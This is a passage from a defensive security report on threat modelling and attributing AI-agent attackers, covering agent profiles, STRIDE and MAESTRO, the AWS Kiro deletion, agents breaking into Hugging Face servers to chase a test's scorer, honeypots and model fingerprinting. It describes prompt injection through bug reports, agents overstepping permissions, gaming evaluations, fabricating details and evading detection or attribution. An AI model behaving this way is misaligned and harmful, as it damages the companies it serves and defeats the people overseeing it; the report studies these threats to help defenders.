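Bollinger and her co-authors explain where the Diamond Model fails in each case. A power-seeking agent has no associates for analysts to trace, although early on they can partly make up for that by looking at its developer and training. Its intent comes from training and rewards that outsiders may never see, and it could do in hours what takes a human group weeks. In the ministry, nobody has intruded, the victim is also the operator, and there may never be a single incident to investigate. Analysts would have to judge whether the system still serves the ministry's interests, which technical evidence can't settle.

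The second set of failures suggests that institutional compromise belongs mostly in a threat model rather than a profile. Suppose the haulage company's programmers gradually stop reading the coding agent's changes, until only the agent can work on the code. To describe that problem, an analyst would have to describe the company: what access it gave the agent, who checks the agent's work, and how hard it would be for programmers to take over the code again.

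### What the July attack changed

The paper, dated 23 June 2026, says that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident that could be used to test its frameworks. An OpenAI agent had got past the blocks on Australia's Medicare portal five days earlier, but OpenAI did not find out until August.

The July attack combined the two profiles. The agents were trying to succeed at a task they had been given, like the ministry's system, but they also took access and computing resources that belonged to others, like the power-seeking agent. The paper had allowed for such combinations, and said that monitoring should catch one escalation in particular, when an authorised system starts acquiring outside resources. But it also cited assessments, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, that deployed systems could not yet do this on their own.

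The attack makes those assessments look out of date. However, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, and one of the two models was never meant for release, so the agents were not quite deployed systems. They also did not copy their own weights or pay for their own computing, so the most alarming parts of the power-seeking profile remain hypothetical.

The agents in this case had a message board on which some gave others assignments, contrary to the paper's claim that an agent has no communications network to trace. Investigators with access to the board could work out which agent had asked which for what, but Hugging Face had no such access during the attack. The paper's claim about speed held up well, since the group got from its first working credentials to several clusters in about two days.

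The Diamond Model's infrastructure corner also needs to change. It separates infrastructure that an attacker controls from infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary, but analysts of AI attackers need to separate the computers that run the model from those it acts through. In July these belonged to different companies, so Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the models.

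### Profiling people before a model's release

When a person directs an AI agent, the threat model still needs a profile of that person. Zhang wants AI developers to write such profiles before they release a model, especially if anyone will be able to download its weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor how they use the model, repair its safeguards or withdraw it.

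Zhang divides the six attributes of an attacker into 29 tiers. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to more than six months. A complete profile takes one tier from each attribute. Zhang describes a five-person criminal group as:

[S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]

This profile describes a small group with an informal leader (C2), advanced technical sophistication (S3), some awareness of the field (P2), its own infrastructure (I3), a budget of between $50,000 and $1 million (F3), and a time frame of between a day and a week (T2). Because the group's weak point is knowledge, Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps it research targets faster over several sessions.

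The developer would fill in the profile before designing any test and treat it as a commitment. It would publish the profiles in its safety policy and explain in the documentation for each new model how the tests matched them. Zhang would also like an outside body to audit this and keep a public register of the profiles, each filed before the results are known.

AI developers vary in how specifically they describe the attackers they plan for. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic's policy describes a hypothetical attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on an attack. Anthropic's policies describe no particular attacker for cyber misuse, and others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Most major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have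 published no descriptions of attackers.

The proposal comes from a master's project, which doesn't test whether two evaluators would assign the same tiers to the same attacker. Its example suggests that they might not. The text describes the criminal group as having intermediate fluency with AI and rented infrastructure, but the group's codes stand for advanced skill and infrastructure that it controls itself. Even so, readers can challenge a developer's assumptions more easily when they are written down this way than when the developer only calls an attacker "low-skilled".

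Defenders should take care when applying these profiles to directed agents, because the profiles measure organisational capacity by the number of people. The highest tier starts at 100 members, so a lone criminal with fifty agents would get the lowest tier. That tier is correct for testing how much a model adds to what the criminal could do alone, but it would badly understate what the criminal and the agents can do together. The profiles don't apply to an overstepping agent, because there is no criminal behind it.

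### What engineers can miss with STRIDE

The haulage company needs a threat model to learn that the coding agent can delete the customer database, because even a perfect profile of the extortion group would not include this.

Engineers usually apply STRIDE to a diagram of the system, with boxes for programs and data stores and arrows for the data that passes between them. They draw a trust boundary wherever data passes between parts that they trust differently, and look hardest for threats there. A customer's bug report crosses one of these boundaries, but the coding agent is already inside with the repository, and its use of its cloud credential is something the diagram shows as permitted.

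The diagram suits agents badly for two reasons. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, trusted in one exchange and potentially hostile in another. The second reason is that engineers draw the arrows in advance, but an agent uses its language model to decide the order of steps as it works, as explained by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Engineers therefore can't draw the exact route an agent will take through a new bug report.

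Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, adds that STRIDE lacks categories for threats peculiar to AI, such as poisoned training data, and does not explicitly cover agents that interact with one another. He recommends it only as a starting point. But its six categories stretch further than this suggests. All of them apply to an overstepping coding agent:

| STRIDE category | What the coding agent might do |
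|---|---|
| Spoofing | Approve its own change with a programmer's saved login |
| Tampering | Rewrite a test so that faulty code passes |
| Repudiation | Make changes that the logs record under a programmer's name |
| Information disclosure | Paste a secret key into a public forum while asking for help |
| Denial of service | Delete the live website in order to rebuild it |
| Elevation of privilege | Use an administrator's key it found in old code |

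Poisoned training data would count as tampering, so the threat categories are less of a problem than the habit of treating parts inside the trust boundary as safe. A team can correct this by drawing another boundary around the agent and checking both its inputs and its outputs. The team can also list everything the agent's credentials allow, though not every sequence of steps the agent might generate.

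### MAESTRO and OWASP's list

Huang's alternative is MAESTRO, a method he published with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an AI system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats. The haulage company could fill them in like this:

- foundation model: the language model the agent uses
- data operations: the code, bug reports and documentation it reads
- agent framework: its scaffolding and the software packages behind it
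- deployment and infrastructure: the build system and the cloud account
- evaluation and observability: the tests and logs that track its work
- security and compliance: the controls that run through all the other layers
- agent ecosystem: the programmers, and any other agents it deals with

The team divides the system into these layers, identifies the threats to each, and then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. It rates the likelihood and impact of what it finds, plans countermeasures, and continues monitoring once they are in place. The search across layers is probably the most useful step, because reviewing each layer alone could miss how an attack connects them. For example, a tampered package enters at the framework layer but does its damage when it reaches the cloud credential in the next layer.

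MAESTRO covers hijacked agents better than agents that overstep their limits on their own. Huang lists misaligned goals among the gaps in older methods, but his example is a trading agent that has been corrupted and maximises losses. Most of the threats in his lists involve someone manipulating, compromising or impersonating an agent, or designing one to evade controls. The lists barely cover agents that cause harm while working normally on an ordinary task.

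OWASP's list of the top ten risks for AI agents came out in December 2025. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) gives the entries, which are roughly:

- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
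- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

The last entry can apply to an agent that nobody has attacked. OWASP (2025) associates it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. But TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as covering "compromised or misaligned agents", which combines two different problems. If an outsider has compromised the coding agent, the haulage company can look for the planted instruction and remove it. There is no such instruction if the agent has overstepped on its own, so the company has to change the task, the permissions or the model. A team that uses the list should therefore split this entry in two.

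There is little evidence that either approach finds more threats than STRIDE does. Huang reports no test of MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied it to a prototype agent that monitors networks, which shows that engineers can use it on a working system. To show that MAESTRO finds more threats than STRIDE, researchers would need to give similar teams the same system and different methods, then compare which real weaknesses each team found. Counting the threats each method lists is a poor substitute because a list can include the same threat more than once. Huang names about 50, but denial of service appears at four layers and model theft at three.

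OWASP (2025) spent over a year on its list and drew on the experience of more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The list is therefore a good guide to what people in the field worry about, but it doesn't measure how often each item on it happens.

For many companies, using a threat-modelling method at all may matter more than which one they choose. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes developers deploying coding assistants and other agents without corresponding threat models. This account is based on conversations with security teams, not a survey, and Huang is promoting his own method. Still, a company in that position would probably learn a good deal from any of the three methods.

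### One system, three attackers

The haulage company can now review its coding agent with three attackers in mind, each of which could destroy or expose the customer database.

An outside attacker starts with no access. The extortion group, or an agent working for it, might trick a programmer into giving up a password, or find a key left in public code. The attacker then has to get into the company's accounts, and the usual defences against intruders apply.

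The group can hijack the coding agent without logging in. It fills in the form for reporting a wrong arrival time and adds an instruction to send the customer database to an outside address. The agent reads the report as part of its job. The important boundary here is between text the agent should read and instructions it should follow, and it is weak because the language model receives both as text. A second login factor won't help, since the agent is already logged in.

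An AI agent can overstep what its user wants without any attacker directing it. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to correct the arrival times by noon. The agent finds inconsistent records in the database and decides that the quickest fix is to delete the database and build a new one. Its permissions allow each command, but the programmer never wanted the database deleted.

Human approval will help only if the person approving knows what the agent is doing. In the App Store trial that Bollinger et al. describe, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking for the right one, and nobody noticed until the researchers went through the logs. A hurried programmer could just as easily approve a request labelled "repair database" without knowing what the agent would do.

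| | Outside attacker | Hijacked agent | Overstepping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | None | Everything the agent can reach | Everything the agent can reach |
| Entry points | Stolen password, leaked key, unpatched website, tampered package | Bug reports, package documentation, web pages, error logs | An ordinary task |
| Trust boundary that matters most | Between the internet and the company's accounts | Between text to read and instructions to follow | Between what the task requires and what the credentials allow |
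| Controls that matter more | Second login factor, patches, checks on packages | Keeping secrets away from agents that read outsiders' text; limits on where the agent can send data | Narrow credentials; informed approval of deletions; a way to report that a task can't be done |
| Controls that matter less | Screening the text the agent reads | Passwords and second login factors | Passwords; screening incoming text |

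The unlimited cloud credential increases the risk in every column. An outside attacker may steal it, a hijacked agent can misuse it on the attacker's behalf, and an overstepping agent can misuse it without being told to.

### The Amazon outage

The December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which followed a routine bug fix, seems to have closely resembled the database example. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarises a Financial Times report in which unnamed employees said that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

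Amazon blames the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than on AI. It says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud bills, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

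Amazon has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells such tools, as GeekWire points out. But Amazon's explanation and the employees' account could both be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and, if the employees are right, Kiro chose to carry it out. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake but replies that an AI agent made this one.

Amazon's explanation is enough to act on in a threat model. The company now requires peer review for access to live systems, which should stop careless mistakes by both engineers and agents. The explanation doesn't help predict how often such outages will happen, because that depends on how often an agent deletes a live system compared with an engineer who has the same permissions. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders would need the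 error rates with and without the tools to check this.

It is harder to say whether Kiro was an attacker. Nobody had ordered the deletion, so it resembles overstepping, but Kiro had permission to delete and was apparently just trying to finish a repair. Bollinger and her co-authors call the outage a small-scale version of institutional compromise. It fits their profile in that an authorised system did harm while pursuing its task, but the profile describes a gradual drift with no clear incident, and this was a sudden failure that lasted 13 hours. Amazon would have learned little from profiling Kiro as a threat actor. A threat model would have been useful whether or not Kiro counted as an attacker, because an engineer could have discovered that the role allowed the deletion without first deciding who might misuse it.

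### How far is a coding agent like an insider?

Bishop Fox recommends treating AI agents as potential insider threats, the term for employees and contractors who misuse their access. The comparison works well for access and trust. Like a programmer, the haulage company's coding agent can reach the repository and the cloud account without breaking in, and colleagues tend to accept its work. Companies already limit what each employee can reach, require a second person for dangerous actions, and cancel access when someone leaves. These measures make sense for an agent too.

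Background checks are harder to apply to AI agents. An employer can look into a programmer's references, debts and criminal record, but a coding agent has none of these. The company can instead run the agent hundreds of times on practice tasks before giving it real credentials, though the agent may behave differently when the tasks look like a test.

Insider threat programs look for grievances, such as a missed promotion or a dispute with a manager. A coding agent can delete a database without having a grievance, so the warning signs are more likely to be in its assignment, such as a task it can't complete with the access it has or a deadline that leaves no time to ask anyone. The company can check for these before the agent starts work.

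The comparison with an employee is weakest on identity. An employee can be in only one place at a time, but the haulage company may have ten copies of its coding agent working at once, all using the same programmer's login. The logs then won't show which copy took an action, or whether the programmer did. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrowly limited or supervised by a person. Giving each copy its own account would at least show who took each action.

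Using copies of one model also weakens the rule that a second person must approve a dangerous action. If the haulage company lets another copy of the same model review the coding agent's changes, the reviewer may make the same mistake or follow the same planted instruction. The supplier can also replace the model while the account keeps its name and permissions, so the company should test an updated agent again before letting it keep the old one's access.

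## Detecting an AI attacker and establishing where it came from

When defenders block a network address or a piece of malware, the attacker has to replace it. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post that became a standard reference, ranks such indicators by how hard they are to replace. Bianco wrote it after the security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese espionage group. Defenders were discussing the domain names listed in the report, and Bianco thought they were neglecting its information about how the group's software behaved.

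The base of the pyramid holds the indicators that attackers can change easily, and the top holds their ways of working. The table applies these levels to the extortion group that attacked the haulage company, first with four people doing the work and then with an AI agent doing it.

| Level | What four people must do once defenders block it | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | Alter one byte of the file | Almost nothing, since this was already nearly free |
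| Network addresses | Rent another server or switch to an anonymous relay | Almost nothing |
| Domain names | Register and pay for a new name, then wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere | The agent fills in the form, but the payment and the wait remain |
| Network and host artefacts (distinctive traces a program leaves in traffic or on a computer) | Work out what gave them away, then rebuild the program | Rebuilding is quick, but the agent still has to guess what gave it away |
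| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it | The agent can often write one and needs no training |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working | The agent may already know several others |

The effort required of attackers falls most near the top of Bianco's pyramid, which is a problem for defenders, who have long tried to detect attackers as high up as they can. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), which presents a MITRE method for writing detections, also assumes that detection higher up makes more work for the attacker. Bianco reasoned that attackers who lose their techniques have to learn new behaviours, which takes longer than anything else. A language model has already learned from descriptions of many techniques, and the agents at Hugging Face tried one route after another. Detecting techniques is still worthwhile because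 it works against anyone who uses them, but blocking one may now gain the defender minutes instead of weeks.

The remaining obstacles have less to do with skill. Writing well doesn't give an agent a valid password, so if the haulage company cancels the clerk's password, the agent has to find or steal another. The agent also needs computing power. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips that run them, and that some designs need 72 or more. Most attackers therefore depend on access to a model on someone else's computers, and the owner of those computers can cut off that access.

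Attackers can steal that access too. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, a security company's account of what its sensors recorded, describes an attacker who set up Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, on somebody else's exposed AI server and used it against third parties. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports on four decoy AI servers put on the internet in the summer of 2026, posing as Ollama, a program for running downloadable models. In 84 days the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Some of those visitors were probably harmless, because researchers and security companies also scan the internet, but strangers are likely to find any model server left open.

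### Timing, decisions and output

If an AI attacker can easily replace its tools and techniques, defenders may do better to look for habits that come from being an AI system. Bollinger and her co-authors grouped candidate habits into timing, decision patterns and output patterns, then asked three experts how well each would distinguish an agent acting on its own from one a person was directing.

The experts considered timing the weakest sign of an AI attacker. An agent can work through the night and issue commands faster than anyone can type, but it can also slow down. A security practitioner recalled that attackers began randomising their timing as soon as they learned that regular intervals gave them away. An expert who studies threat models expected a rogue agent to work only during office hours. An AI safety researcher thought an agent with no deadline might work at an ordinary pace without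 intending to deceive anyone. Another interviewee gave a real example of inhuman timing, an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but he too expected later agents to avoid this.

Decision patterns ranked in the middle. The experts saw almost no difference between how an autonomous agent and a human-directed one respond to a single obstacle, such as a firewall, but differences may appear over a whole attack. Human criminals buy passwords and rent services from one another, while an agent could do everything itself and leave no trace in those markets. An agent may also do something that makes no sense for a human attacker. The AI safety researcher gave the example of an agent that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source project.

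All three considered the attacker's output the most reliable sign of an AI, especially when the work is more thorough than it needs to be, because people get tired and do the minimum. In the practitioner's example, a person hiding malicious code might disguise one function and rename a few variables, while an autonomous agent would disguise the entire codebase. A related sign is a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack worthy of a state intelligence service on a trivial target.

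The attack on Hugging Face fits this description well, since about 700 agents broke into a company for the sake of a test result. But while the attack was under way, Hugging Face could see only the skill. A victim who sees an expensive-looking operation will naturally assume it has an important purpose, and may not notice the mismatch until someone finds the agents' task. Over-thoroughness has a different weakness as evidence. Agents are over-thorough because they don't try to save effort, and this is equally true of agents working for criminals. Over-thoroughness is therefore better evidence that a machine chose the steps than that nobody ordered the attack.

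The panel also had only three people. All three acknowledged that they knew of no well-documented attack by a fully autonomous AI, so their judgements are informed guesses. There is hardly any data to test those judgements because, as the practitioner pointed out, security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI. The researchers separately interviewed an engineer who was sceptical of automatic alarms for unusual behaviour in general. "We never really succeeded at that," he said, and signatures that people had written for known threats had worked better.

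### What honeypots have caught

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so everyone who enters it is worth investigating. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research built to catch AI agents. The researchers placed decoy servers at ten internet addresses in several countries and hid messages in the text that the servers return. One was a request for any language model reading it to run a meaningless command, "cat8193". A simple script would ignore the request, and a person might obey it but would need several seconds to read and type. The agents that the researchers tested in advance typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

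In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and the researchers identified eight possible AI agents. In one of the two sessions they describe, the visitor obeyed the hidden message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In the other, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, and they suspect that visitor was a person who happened to follow the instructions.

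These results support the experts' low opinion of timing. Most of the ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed can distinguish a machine from a person but not an AI agent from a simple script. The total of eight detections is too small to support strong conclusions, because a test that wrongly flagged one interaction in a million would produce about as many. The total also doesn't mean that one attacker in a million was an AI agent, because a single attacker can account for thousands of interactions.

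Some agents may also have recognised the decoy and left. *Honeyval* (2026) reports tests in which hacking agents mostly recognised honeypots with fixed responses, while honeypots that used a language model to answer fooled most of them. Palisade's server ran on a modified version of a standard program with largely prepared responses. It would also have missed any agent that directly targeted a chosen company, since it could catch only agents searching for an open server.

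The hidden message has also become less effective. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the builders of Palisade's honeypot, tested the same style of message on agents running five newer models, asking each agent to report its model to a certain address. In 30 runs, no agent gave its own model's name, and every agent identified the message as an attempt to manipulate it. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess on this point, the agent also called the server a trap, and agents reported the message to their operators. But they also sent something to the address 27 times, such as an empty form or an invented name. A script that can't read would have sent nothing, so a message like this may still reveal that a language model is present, though it would also warn whoever runs the model.

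Pasquini and colleagues have since put a few decoys of a newer design on the internet. These have recorded real attacks by AI agents, including one that the researchers identified as DeepSeek-V4.1, a Chinese model, running in its developer's own scaffolding. The researchers call such findings sparse. As of November 2026, honeypots have therefore shown that AI agents attack strangers' servers, but they do not provide a usable estimate of what share of attackers are AI agents.

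### Why most alarms would be false

That missing share matters because the chance that an alarm is right depends on how common its cause is. In a hypothetical example, defenders examine 10,000 intrusions, 1% of them caused by undirected agents (overstepping or escaped ones). The defenders have two tests, one for inhuman speed and one for over-thoroughness.

| | Speed | Over-thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
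| Share of undirected agents that the test flags | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other intrusions that it flags by mistake | 20% | 2% |
| Correct alarms | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms | 1,980 of 9,900 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Probability that an alarm is correct | 90 / 2,070 ≈ 4% | 60 / 258 ≈ 23% |

The speed test catches more of the agents, but its alarms are nearly useless as evidence because ordinary scripts are also fast and far more common. The over-thoroughness test misses 40 agents. Its alarms are over five times stronger as evidence, though about three in four are still false.

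Requiring both tests to agree helps only if they respond to different things. If their errors were independent, 54 undirected agents and about 40 other intrusions would trigger both, and the probability that an intrusion flagged by both came from an undirected agent would rise to 58%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If all 198 false alarms for over-thoroughness came from agents working for criminals, those agents would probably be fast as well, and all 198 would trigger both tests. The probability would then be 54 / 252, or 21%, slightly worse than with over-thoroughness alone. The second test could instead check for something unrelated to speed or thoroughness, such as whether the intruder bought its passwords from other criminals.

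The answer also depends on the assumed 1%. If undirected agents caused 10% of intrusions, an over-thoroughness alarm from the same test would be right 77% of the time. Until someone measures the real share, defenders should treat such an alarm as a reason to ask the owner of the attacking computers what is running on them, but not as a reason to stop looking for a human intruder.

### From "who?" to "what, and under whose control?"

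Attribution has traditionally meant finding the people responsible for an attack. When the attacker is an AI, it means identifying both the system that carried out the attack and who could direct or stop that system. Researchers have made more technical progress on identifying the system.

Pasquini and his co-authors built decoy services that make an attacking agent reveal something about itself as it pursues its goal. One of them holds the access keys for a set of electrical substations. Before releasing the keys, it requires the caller to name its model, as if this were part of the connection procedure, and to write several short texts, such as an entry for an operator's log. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the researchers compare these texts with samples from known models to infer which one wrote them.

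The test covered 15 models. Combining the stated name with the accent identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs on two decoys. The accent alone identified it in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, using a classifier that had already seen the same models doing the same kinds of task. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, so the accent is informative, but most of the accuracy came from agents that gave their model's name.

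An attacker can tell agents to give a false name. When the researchers did this with agents running six of the models, the agents complied in 92% of runs, and identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. However, the classifier had samples from every model in the experiment, and an attacker who knows about the method could have a different model rewrite the texts.

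Scaffolding, which the paper calls the harness, also leaves traces. One decoy leaks three credentials in a log. Hermes Agent, a popular scaffolding program, shortens certain kinds of secret before the model reads them, so a defender who sees a credential come back shortened can tell which program handled it. Another test delays an answer for 150 seconds and records how the program reacts. The researchers used such signs to pick the right program out of four in 92% of runs. These signs are artefacts in Bianco's pyramid, and the agent may not be aware of them or able to change them.

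None of this reveals who is in control, because a criminal, a spy and a careless company can all run the same model in the same scaffolding. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on decoys, reports that ARTEX, a security-testing agent, appeared as free software in July 2026 and that its author withdrew it in October. That month Microsoft published a report on a state-backed campaign that had used it. A company that found signs of ARTEX in its logs could suspect that state, but also anyone else who had downloaded the program.

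Human mistakes can still reveal which AI system an attacker used. According to Pasquini and colleagues, analysts at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and scaffolding in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed.

### Four explanations of one incident

Suppose that one night the account used by the haulage company's coding agent copies the customer database to a storage address outside the company. The log entry would look the same whether a person ordered the copy, a planted instruction hijacked the agent, the agent overstepped while carrying out an innocent task, or a backup script had a mistyped address.

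| Explanation | Evidence for it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human order | The order in the agent's instructions; a login from an unfamiliar place; the name of whoever rents the storage | The company; the inference provider; the storage company |
| Hijack | The storage address, or a request to send data there, in a bug report or web page the agent read beforehand | The company, if it keeps what the agent reads |
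| Overstepping | A task that the copy would serve; no order or planted text; storage that the agent set up itself | The company; the inference provider |
| Ordinary fault | The same copy at the same time every night; a recent change to the script; no request to the model just before the copy | The company; its cloud provider |

The quickest check is whether the agent was running. If the inference provider has no record of a request from the company that night, the company should examine its scripts or look for an intruder using the agent's account directly.

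If the agent was running, the company can recreate the situation on a test system and run it repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. If the agent copies the database in 15 of 20 runs when a certain bug report is present, and in none of 20 when it is missing, the bug report is almost certainly the cause. If the agent copies the database equally often without the report, the instruction planted in it made no difference, and the company should look more closely at the agent's task. The test requires the same version of the model, which the supplier may since have replaced. It also requires a complete record of what the agent read, which few companies will have unless they decided in advance to keep one.

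Some incidents will have more than one explanation. A programmer might tell an agent to get the data out of the old system "by any means" before morning. If the agent then uses a stranger's storage, the instruction partly explains the intrusion, even though the programmer didn't order it. The analyst can give each explanation a probability and say what evidence would change that probability.

An outside victim has much less evidence. If the account had copied a supplier's records instead, the supplier would have only the login and a network address. To find out who controlled the agent, it would have to trace the address to the owner of a computer, the owner to whoever was running the agent, and the agent to an account with an inference provider. Any of these parties may refuse to help or may not know. In the case Zenity describes, the trail would have led first to the owner of the hijacked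 AI server, who was also a victim. At Hugging Face, the trail reached OpenAI only because each company held part of the evidence and they were already in contact.

### What inference providers can see

The inference provider appears in several of these chains, and Bollinger and colleagues consider it the best place to watch. The most capable models need so much hardware that only a few companies run them, and an agent that depends on one of these models has to send the provider a request for every step of its reasoning. The cybersecurity director they interviewed called monitoring traffic to those companies' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

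That advice covers two kinds of observation. An outsider who monitors network traffic can see that a computer is contacting a provider, but not the content of its requests. The provider can see the account, the prompts and the model's answers.

Traffic monitoring is most useful where no AI traffic should exist. If the haulage company's backup server starts to contact a model provider, someone should investigate at once. The programmers' computers contact one all day, so the same traffic from them means little. Bollinger and her co-authors accept that legitimate use is now too common for volume alone to be a reliable signal. A larger gap is that when the extortion group's agent runs on a rented server, its requests to the model leave from that server and never cross the haulage company's network. In July, monitoring at Hugging Face would not have revealed requests to a model, because the models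 and the programs that called them were elsewhere.

Providers are in a much better position, as Anthropic showed when it reconstructed the GTG-1002 campaign from its own records. They can link requests that came through one account and shut the account down. But that campaign's operators split their work into tasks that looked harmless individually, and an attacker could spread such tasks over several providers so that none sees the whole. Some providers also let business customers switch off all logging of prompts and answers. Customers have good reasons to do this, such as protecting medical or legal secrets, but the most useful evidence may then not have been recorded when an incident is investigated.

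The main objection is that attackers can avoid commercial providers by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. Bollinger's paper cites a survey of 8,608 models on Hugging Face that had been modified to remove safety training. Users had downloaded these models 43.1 million times. The modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. An agent that runs on such a model, on the attacker's own hardware, leaves almost nothing for an outsider to observe until it reaches a victim's systems.

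Several of the interviewees were less worried. A software engineer described models on hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart", and rising hardware prices may push more users towards the large providers. This is reassuring about hobbyists with home computers, but much less so about states, or criminal groups that can rent or steal a proper server. DeepSeek, whose model Palo Alto Networks found in a real attack, publishes its models' weights, so an attacker can use them through DeepSeek, through another hosting company or on their own machine.

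Provider monitoring catches some kinds of attacker more reliably than others. It should work best on overstepping agents, because their operators are paying customers with nothing to hide, and on criminals who prefer the best commercial models. It will mostly miss a careful spy who runs a model on a private server. If providers report fewer attacks one year, defenders can't tell from that alone whether attacks have declined or attackers have moved to models that providers don't monitor.

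### Transcripts that users share

Users are another source, since they sometimes post what an AI system did in their conversations. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects these posts and looks for signs that a system deceived its user, ignored instructions or pursued a goal of its own. It has reported 698 incidents from over 183,000 shared transcripts.

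Bollinger and her co-authors place this method among their three highest priorities. It draws on real use rather than laboratory tests, and anyone can do it without a company's permission. They are not fully independent, since their expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, also co-wrote the Observatory's work, but the advantages are real. For overstepping agents in particular, the collection may show which kinds of misconduct are appearing before any of them causes a serious incident.

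The figures can't be read as a rate. Dividing 698 by 183,000 gives about 0.4%, but people share conversations that they find striking, and millions of dull ones never appear. Some posts may also be jokes or advertising. One of the paper's interviewees mentioned a social network supposedly populated by AI agents, where people turned out to be operating or directing many of the accounts.

A more serious limit for defenders is that the Observatory only captures misconduct that somebody notices and is willing to publish, so it can't replace reports from victims and operators. A criminal won't post the transcript of his agent's attack. The haulage company might never learn that its agent had logged in to a supplier's website, and if it did, its lawyers would probably advise against posting the evidence.

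### Who tells whom

Such reports exist, but almost no system connects them. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face exchanged information about stolen credentials within days, which helped both. The Australian government waited weeks to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare portal. Anthropic publicly reported GTG-1002 but left out the addresses and file hashes that other companies could have searched for. In each case the developer decided for itself what to disclose and when.

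Public databases take reports from anyone. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. Nearly every entry has the basic facts, such as the date, the system and the harmed party, but contributors usually leave the optional fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure empty. To count overstepping agents, an analyst would therefore have to read the entries one at a time. No government or company has a duty to investigate what people submit, according to Bollinger's paper.

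Companies in finance and energy already share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, and American officials have proposed one for AI. Its value would depend on what members had to disclose. One of Bollinger's interviewees thought voluntary sharing of AI safety data was "deeply unlikely" because companies distrust one another and gain little from being open. The interviewee saw regulation as the only realistic way to get companies to share this data.

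A victim could send a short but useful report containing the times of the attack, the network addresses and credentials the attacker used, and a sample of its commands. A provider could use these to search its own records for a matching account. In return, the victim needs to know whether the agent is still running, what it was trying to achieve and what it took. If the provider had kept the records, it could answer all three questions without handing over a customer's whole history.

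The victim also needs a way to check the answer. Practitioners told Bollinger and her co-authors to treat AI companies as interested parties, even when they publish safety reports. A company may want to make its model look powerful, make its controls look sound or blame someone else for its mistake, and it can do any of these by leaving out facts, without saying anything false. Victims can also be wrong, as Hugging Face was in its first guess about the intruder.

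The July attack shows what independent investigators can add. Both companies had described it as a hunt for the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues saw it mostly as a hunt for clues to the test's scorer. This matters to defenders because such an agent may be as drawn to systems that hold information about scoring as to those that hold the solutions. But the investigators' access depended on OpenAI's consent. A standing arrangement would have to settle in advance who chooses the investigators, which records the company must preserve for them, and whether they can publish a finding that the company disputes.

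## Estimating how likely and how harmful AI attackers are

Victims, developers and governments share so little about attacks by AI agents that nobody can look up how often these attacks happen. Defenders can still estimate the frequency from three factors. Capability is whether a system can carry out an attack if it tries. Propensity is how often it tries in given conditions. Access is whether it has what it needs for the attempt, such as a model that will run, the right tools and a network route to the victim.

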